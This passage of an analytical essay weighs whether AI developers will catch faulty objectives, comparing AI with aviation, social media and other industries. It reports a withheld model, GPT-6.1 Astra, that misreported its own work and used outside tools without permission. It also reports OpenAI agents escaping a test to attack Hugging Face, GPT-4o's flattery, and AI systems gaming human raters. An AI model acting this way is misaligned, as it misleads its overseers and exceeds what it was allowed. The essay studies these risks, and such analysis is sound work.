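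Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations, although the committee's fact sheet disputes this for the sensor. If it did comply, the regulations were too weak. According to Insurance Journal's *House Report Slams FAA, Boeing for ‘Horrific Culmination’ of Failures* (2020), Boeing told reporters that it had "learned many hard lessons" and that the revised design had received more than 375,000 hours of engineering and testing and 1,300 test flights. By then the grounding had cost Boeing billions of dollars.

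The two crashes are rare exceptions among tens of millions of flights a year, so they don't cancel out aviation's safety record. But they disprove the claim that nobody competent would be so careless with lives at stake, because Boeing was highly competent. The worst decisions came where commercial pressure was strong and the regulator depended on the company's own staff.

### Restraint among AI developers

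The best recent evidence for the stakes claim in AI is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company confirmed in September 2026 that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. Jain said it was also more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

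In this case, the testing claim held. Tests exposed the problem, and managers acted on the results before any customer was harmed, which they had not done with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in 2025. OpenAI did this even though it meant giving up a more capable product in a very competitive market.

It is less clear how much OpenAI gave up by cancelling the model. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so its customers already had something new. Zeff called the decision a "rare case" among major developers and pointed out that it followed a summer of reports about AI systems going rogue. One of those incidents was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents, so the company may have become more careful because it had just seen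 the harm carelessness could do. The tests were also well suited to catching a model that was worse than its predecessor, but could more easily have missed a fault that both models shared.

Developers have adopted safety frameworks so that such decisions would depend less on the mood at the time. In a framework, a company names dangerous abilities in advance, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. If tests suggest that a model has reached a threshold, the company must add specified safeguards before it releases the model or, in some cases, continues developing it. Anthropic published the first framework in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish their own.

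These frameworks have changed some launches. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached a capability threshold related to weapons. Taking this precaution without confirming the danger is what we would expect if developers are more careful when the stakes are higher.

Governments have also gained access to some models before release. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US government's AI Safety Institute test their models, and its British counterpart has done similar work. Outside testers with no product to sell may find faults that a company's staff miss or play down. But these agreements were voluntary, and the companies still decided whether to release their models. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, cannot deliver a new type of plane until the FAA approves it.

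### Promises under competition

Some companies have broken or weakened their commitments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the customary report on safety tests, then published the report weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise, though the company said it had met its commitments. Elon Musk's xAI missed its own deadline for a finished framework by about three months.

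OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to do so openly, and only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to stop training more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place first. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for one company to make such promises while its competitors raced ahead. Anthropic promised instead to report more publicly on risks.

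This reasoning is defensible, and it exposes a weakness in the idea that developers will be careful because a disaster would hurt them too. Suppose four companies each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster that harms everyone. The total risk is about 7.8%. If one company halves its own risk by moving more slowly, the total falls only to 6.8%, while that company alone is delayed and may lose its lead to a less careful competitor. If all four halve their risks, the total falls to 3.9%. Each company could sincerely want all four to do this and still not slow down first.

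In September 2026 Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who head OpenAI and Anthropic, joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Leaders can make this call and still carry on at full speed until everyone agrees to slow down.

Outside assessments of companies' safety practices are mixed. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded eight developers on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. The institute campaigns for slower development, so its marking may be strict. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, a review by more than a hundred experts chaired by Bengio, found that twelve companies had published or updated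 safety frameworks during 2025, but that most such efforts were still voluntary and evidence of how well they worked was limited.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack provided more direct evidence than a company's promises, because it dealt with what happened. The attack came during a test of dangerous abilities, where the need for caution was obvious. The attack resembles Uber's crash more than Facebook's feed, since the developer knew the system was experimental and relied on a safeguard that failed.

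### What makes carelessness expensive

High stakes alone are not enough to make developers careful. Boeing still needed the FAA, and Uber stopped keeping two operators in each car. In both industries, the safest developers faced someone who could withhold permission, demand information or penalize them. AI developers face some of this pressure, but less.

| Source of pressure | Commercial aviation | AI developers |
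|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | Regulators certify each new model against published standards | No equivalent certificate; governments have tested some models |
| Reports of accidents and near misses | Long-established official and confidential systems | California and the EU require reports of some serious incidents |
| Independent investigation | The NTSB and similar agencies elsewhere | No permanent equivalent; METR has investigated one attack |
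| Liability | Airlines and manufacturers regularly pay for deaths | Courts have yet to settle whether a chatbot counts as a product |

The legal duties are recent. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Such a fine is very small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, though a public finding that the company broke its own rules might hurt it more. The EU's stricter AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

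Reporting rules work only if companies admit what happened. An airline can read about a near miss at a competitor and learn from it. If California is right that OpenAI did not disclose most of the times it lost control of agents in testing, other developers had no chance to learn from those incidents.

The 737 MAX also shows how such institutions can decay. The FAA had the legal power to reject the design but relied on Boeing employees for much of the checking. Under safety frameworks, AI companies likewise run many of the tests and decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company that finds its model has crossed one must accept delay and expense, so it has the same reason as Boeing to underestimate the danger.

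Liability is also limited by what a company can pay, which matters more as the possible harm grows. A company worth $500 billion would lose no more in court over a $5 trillion disaster than over a $500 billion one, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it equally from both. This is rarely a problem in aviation, because even a terrible crash costs much less than a large manufacturer is worth. When the possible harm exceeds what a company is worth, the pressure to be careful has to come before release, from a regulator or from rules that competitors must follow too.

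## What does the record predict for advanced AI?

Advanced AI would match or exceed human experts at most tasks and act with little supervision. Such a system would cause a catastrophe through a bad objective only if a competent developer left out something important, testing missed the omission, nobody repaired it in time, and the system was powerful enough for the delay to be disastrous. Past cases provide good evidence that developers omit things and that tests miss them. The evidence on repair is mixed, and no past system was powerful enough to test the last condition.

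### How correction went in past cases

The Boeing 737 MAX was mainly a design failure, but the table includes it because it is the clearest example of a repair that came too late.

| Case | How visible was the harm? | How long did correction take? | Who forced it? | Could anyone undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 flash crash | Obvious in prices within minutes | Minutes until an automatic trading halt, five weeks until new rules | The exchange, then the regulator | Mostly, by cancelling the worst trades |
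| GPT-4o's flattery | Users noticed within days | Four or five days | Users who complained | Mostly, by restoring an older version |
| ChatGPT and users' delusions | Mostly hidden in private conversations | About five months after early warnings | OpenAI, after emails from users | Not for the worst affected |
| Health-care software | Hidden, because it predicted costs well | Fairly quick once someone found the fault | Outside researchers | Only for future patients |
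| Facebook's "angry" weight | Clear to some employees, hidden from the public | About three years | Employees | The weight, yes; any effect on politics, perhaps not |
| Predictive policing | Missing from police records | No repair; the programmes ended after six years or more | Campaigners, inspectors and tight budgets | Not easily, for people whom police had arrested |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Obvious after the first crash | Too long to prevent a second crash | Foreign regulators, then the American one | No |

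A repair comes in time only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to repair < time until grave harm

The cases differ in where the delay arose. In 2010 the exchange spent no time deciding, because it had already installed software that halted trading automatically. Facebook could have fixed the "angry" weight by changing one number, so it spent nearly all of the three years deciding. Chicago's police could not have learned from their own records what those records left out. Boeing knew it had a problem after the first crash, but fixing the software took longer than the few months before the second crash.

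Correction worked best when the harm appeared quickly, someone could see it, and it could be reversed. It also helped if an outside authority could act without the developer's consent. The flash crash met all these conditions. No authority stepped in over GPT-4o's flattery, but the problem was obvious and easy to reverse, and public ridicule gave OpenAI a reason to hurry.

Seven cases are too few to establish a general law, and well-known failures are probably worse than average.

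Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a similar distinction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that when a car or aircraft fails, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Harm from social media is much harder to trace, and researchers still disagree about it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

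### Would the same conditions hold?

Some harms from advanced AI would be obvious, such as a power cut or a crashed vehicle, but a developer can be slow to recognise even a dramatic failure, as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), Hugging Face reported the break-in to the FBI without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI revealed only later that its own agents were responsible. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* points out that there had been signs during training, when the models probed their surroundings and communicated with each other more and more often, and that this "was not that hidden".

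Reporting rules may not make such incidents public. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the European duty to report has important limits, and that American state laws may also be poorly suited to events like the Hugging Face attack. It cites two earlier incidents that became known only later. One involved RubyGems, a software distribution service, and the other was a breach of an Australian government health portal.

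Whether a developer can undo a deployment depends on who controls the system. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o because it controlled the computers that ran the model. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. No developer can reverse deaths, or easily take back control of an institution that depends on a system. Outside authority over AI is also weaker than over aviation, because no regulator certifies AI models before release.

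In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Bengio remarks that more powerful agents leave less time to react. This concerns the right-hand side of the inequality, the time until grave harm. Greater capability shortens that time and makes gaps in an objective easier to exploit, but it does not make a committee decide faster. Automatic safeguards like the exchange's can help, provided somebody has worked out in advance what should trigger them.

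### Reasons to expect the pattern to continue

Russell argued in the same thread that if developers keep writing down a fixed objective and keep improving the machine's ability to achieve it, the results will get worse wherever the objective is wrong. This case for applying the record to advanced AI does not depend on how future systems will work. LeCun replied that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because systems were trained in advance and could not depart from what they had learned when carrying out their tasks. He also said that nobody had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies in the real world. His description fit most AI in 2019, but it no longer holds. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found a way out of their test environment that their developer had not intended.

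*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how such failures could accumulate. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, starts from the fact that machine learning is much better at pursuing goals people can measure than goals they cannot. For instance, a system can learn by trial and error to reduce the number of reported crimes, but it is harder to train one to prevent crime. In his account, society gets more and more of what it can measure as AI improves. People notice some of the measures' flaws and fix them, and life gets better for a while. Eventually AI systems run so much of the economy, with such complicated effects, that people can no longer tell what is going wrong or change course.

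In the comments below the post, Christiano wrote that he was picturing the most likely ways for people to fail despite trying to make AI safe. He thought developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people, for example by training them to take actions whose results would look acceptable on video. But he worried that the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong. The workshop's owner in the earlier example had the same difficulty, since the trial looked good until staff ran out of idle hours. Christiano also said that his median expectation was success.

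One historical objection to this story is that people usually notice when an optimiser gives them an absurd answer, but a system that acts by itself and has learned what people will accept would make mistakes that are harder to see. In the early 1950s the mathematician George Dantzig used a new optimisation method to plan his own diet, and the first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts he gave up and ate sensibly. Dantzig could catch these mistakes before they did any harm because the computer only made recommendations and the amounts were obviously wrong.

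Competition could also stop people from abandoning a bad measure. In the discussion of *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, Christiano argued that organisations with easily measured goals tend to outcompete those whose goals are harder to measure. An organisation that held back for the sake of something it could not measure might fall behind its competitors.

The researcher Carl Shulman doubted that the slow decline in Christiano's story would be stable. If people had AI that mostly did what they wanted, he argued, they would use it to build better AI and to reverse damage such as Facebook's pursuit of clicks. If they could no longer reverse such damage, they would go on to lose nearly all control. On this view, the number of flawed objectives matters less than whether people can still undo them. The record provides evidence about that only for systems that people could switch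 off.

### Reasons to expect something different

LeCun's main reason for optimism is that people can change a machine's objective directly, partly by training the machine to behave differently. This would shorten the repair time, but only if the people in charge wanted to change the objective. Facebook's "angry" weight was already easy to change and still lasted for three years.

LeCun also suggested using AI to supervise AI. He told Bengio that if people could build systems clever enough to foil attempts to set their objectives, they could build equally powerful systems to set those objectives. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one program produces pictures of faces, for example, and a second learns to tell them from real photographs. Bengio answered that such judges tend to be biased, and that a program trained against a fixed judge tends to settle on one kind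 of output that the judge accepts. This is another example of Goodhart's law, in which the measure is a program. An AI supervisor can still be useful, but it also needs correcting.

Narayanan and Kapoor put less weight on a system's objective than on what it has the power to do. They doubt that anyone can make a model reliably safe in every context, so they would limit its access, monitor it and add circuit breakers that stop it automatically. They also think organisations will require a system to work reliably on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If someone asks a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it runs red lights or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before it controls a factory. They expect systems trained to pursue a single objective over a long period in the open world to be more ineffective than dangerous.

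The argument that developers would test a system on minor tasks first is better than the claim that nobody would choose a bad objective, because it allows for mistakes. It fits the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld after tests. It fits the Hugging Face attack less well, because the agents did the damage during a test. Such testing protects the public only if the tests are contained.

Commentators disagree about what went wrong there. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls it a "textbook-perfect" example of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its makers did not intend. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that basic engineering practices would have prevented it, and that talk of rogue machines lets the company avoid responsibility. The title of the Foundation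 for American Innovation's piece calls the attack a "normal accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that complex, tightly connected systems produce even when their operators are careful. Neither of the last two readings supports the idea that competence alone will prevent such events, because Khlaaf's implies that a leading developer neglected ordinary precautions, and Perrow's term implies that ordinary precautions were not enough.

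Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies under competition have often cut corners on safety, citing garment factories, steamboats, mines and meatpacking. They think regulation ended this by making companies bear the costs of accidents. The history supports their view that societies can correct bad incentives, but societies often did so after many people had died. New York rewrote its factory laws after the Triangle fire of 1911, which killed 146 garment workers. A society can learn from a disaster this way only if it survives it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a company could become so big and powerful that its failure might "take down civilization with it", but they see that concentration of power as a bigger problem than AI accidents.

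They have also said what would make their framework fail. Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?*, the text of a conference talk, that it remains correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself recursively. In October 2026 he was still arguing that past revolutionary technologies provide a road map, according to The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026). Others think the discontinuity may be close. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year, and that Christiano had gone on a podcast to warn about this. If such researchers did arrive, a large failure could follow a small one too quickly for anyone to learn much from the small one.

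### What if nothing has come close to catastrophe?

Sceptics can point out that none of the harms in the record endangered humanity. People lost money, saw angrier posts, missed medical care or died in accidents. LeCun went further in 2019 and said that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such".

If developers had deployed 1,000 systems without a catastrophe, we could be 95% confident that the risk was below about 0.3% per system, provided future systems were like the past ones. But a news feed or a trading program could not have ended civilisation whatever its objective, so the fact that it didn't is almost no evidence about a system that could. Similarly, if a driver has had a dozen scrapes at 20 miles an hour, they show that he misjudges gaps, and the fact that nobody died does not show that he would be safe at 80.

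The same reasoning limits what Russell can infer from the record. Past mistakes that did limited harm do not show that a future one will be catastrophic. The record can support a forecast of how often developers will make mistakes, but a forecast of how bad the worst mistake will be has to come from an argument about what advanced AI could do.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk", meaning the true risk may be zero and further research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled out a collision. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to treating such risks as a separate, lower-priority category. The asteroid example supports that objection, since astronomers could rule out a collision only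 by treating the risk as worth measuring. Powerful AI is harder to study safely than an asteroid, because developers learn about it partly by building it.

### Does understanding make up for a vague objective?

Language models can already fill in much of what an instruction leaves out. If advanced AI does this better, developers will have to specify far less, and much of the record will be out of date.

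But a system can know an aim without having been trained to pursue it, as the April version of GPT-4o showed. The much more capable system in Christiano's video example needs an excellent understanding of what people want in order to predict which videos they will rate as acceptable. But training would reward it for the rating, and the same understanding would also help it arrange scenes that look good.

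Better understanding weakens one part of the case for carry-over. A machine so literal that it floods a town to keep a reservoir level now seems much less likely, and Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that simple tests would catch it. A more plausible failure is a system that passes those tests because it can infer what the testers are looking for. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, and note that defenders can examine a model's internals and use other AI to catch it. That hope is reasonable, but it depends on detection methods keeping up with systems' ability to deceive.

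### Why the number of developers matters

The claim that no competent developer would deploy a dangerous objective has to be true of every developer at once. Suppose ten developers can build advanced AI and each has a 5% chance of deploying a system with a dangerous omission. If their chances are independent, the probability that all ten avoid it is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The chance of at least one lapse is therefore

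1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

If each of ten developers has a 1% chance of a lapse, the chance that at least one lapses is about 10%. To keep that chance below 1%, each developer would have to reduce its own risk to about one in a thousand. Developers also release more than one system. If all ten release five systems each, with a 1% chance of a lapse per release, the chance of at least one lapse rises to about 40%.

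Tests or repairs may still catch a lapse before it becomes a catastrophe. If they catch 19 out of 20 lapses, the original 40% falls to about 2.5%.

Real developers' risks are not independent, because they use similar training methods, hire from the same small group of people and rely on similar tests. Shared methods make it less likely that any developer lapses, but more likely that all of them lapse at once and leave no sound system available. Suppose ten developers each have a 5% risk of a lapse, and half of that risk comes from a fault in a method they all share. The chance of at least one lapse is then about 24%, compared with 40% if the risks were independent, but the chance that all ten lapse together rises from about one in ten trillion to 2.5%.

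Shared information is more clearly helpful, because one company's near miss can warn the others. Regulation can lower every developer's risk, and it matters most for the least careful. If nine developers each have a 0.5% chance of a lapse and a tenth has a 20% chance, the chance of at least one lapse is about 24%, and most of that comes from the tenth. Competition can raise every developer's risk by encouraging them all to cut the same corners.

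The number of developers is also likely to grow. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones. They conclude that restricting a few leading companies would gain little time, and that governments should invest in resilience, such as better security for hospitals and power grids. The essay is mainly about misuse, but their 2025 essay argues that the same defences would help against misaligned AI. This advice makes sense even for someone who rejects the rest of their outlook, because such defences do not depend on every developer being careful.

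Developers can also cause harm without being careless. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members all want to do good and can each act without the others' consent. In one example, a team of scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV must decide whether to publish. Each member estimates the net benefit of acting, and some will overestimate it. If anyone who judges the action worthwhile goes ahead, the outcome depends on the most optimistic member's estimate.

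Suppose releasing an AI system has a true value of −1, where a negative value means net harm. Each developer estimates this value with a random error whose standard deviation is 1, and releases the system if the estimate is above zero. One developer alone would release it 16% of the time. With ten developers making independent estimates, at least one would release it 82% of the time. If they agreed to release it only when at least six of the ten were in favour, the chance of release would drop to about 0.2%.

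Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position share their reasoning, allow for the likelihood that whoever is keenest to act has overestimated the benefits, or defer to the group. Competing companies would find this hard, since each would have to give up a product it sincerely believes is safe. The unilateralist's curse also depends on errors being at least partly independent, so deferring to the group will not help if all the developers share a mistaken optimism.

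### What to expect, and how confidently

At least one capable developer will very likely deploy an advanced system whose objective omits or underweights something important. Competent organisations in several industries have done this, including OpenAI, whose own guidelines named the fault. We can't estimate a rate from the record, but with many developers and releases, even a low rate would make at least one case very likely.

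How quickly developers fix a fault should depend mostly on the kind of harm it causes. When users can see a fault and dislike it, developers will probably fix it within days or weeks. Faults that users enjoy, that earn money or that harm outsiders are likely to last for months or years, unless someone with power over the developer intervenes. This forecast deserves moderate confidence. The pattern recurs in quite different businesses, but it rests on few well-documented cases, and better monitoring could shorten the delays.

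The probability of a catastrophe is unknown. It depends on whether AI improves gradually enough for early failures to be small, and on whether people can still reverse what a system has done. Russell's hope of early warnings relies on both. He also said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that if people could not work out how to prevent a disaster, they would probably strongly restrict further development.

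The Hugging Face attack can reasonably count as such a warning. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* reports that OpenAI responded by speeding up work on training its agents to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible, and raises the concern that this treats the symptoms. A useful test over the next few years will be whether developers repair faults sooner after the first signs as the systems become more capable. Outsiders can measure that only if developers disclose when the first signs appeared.
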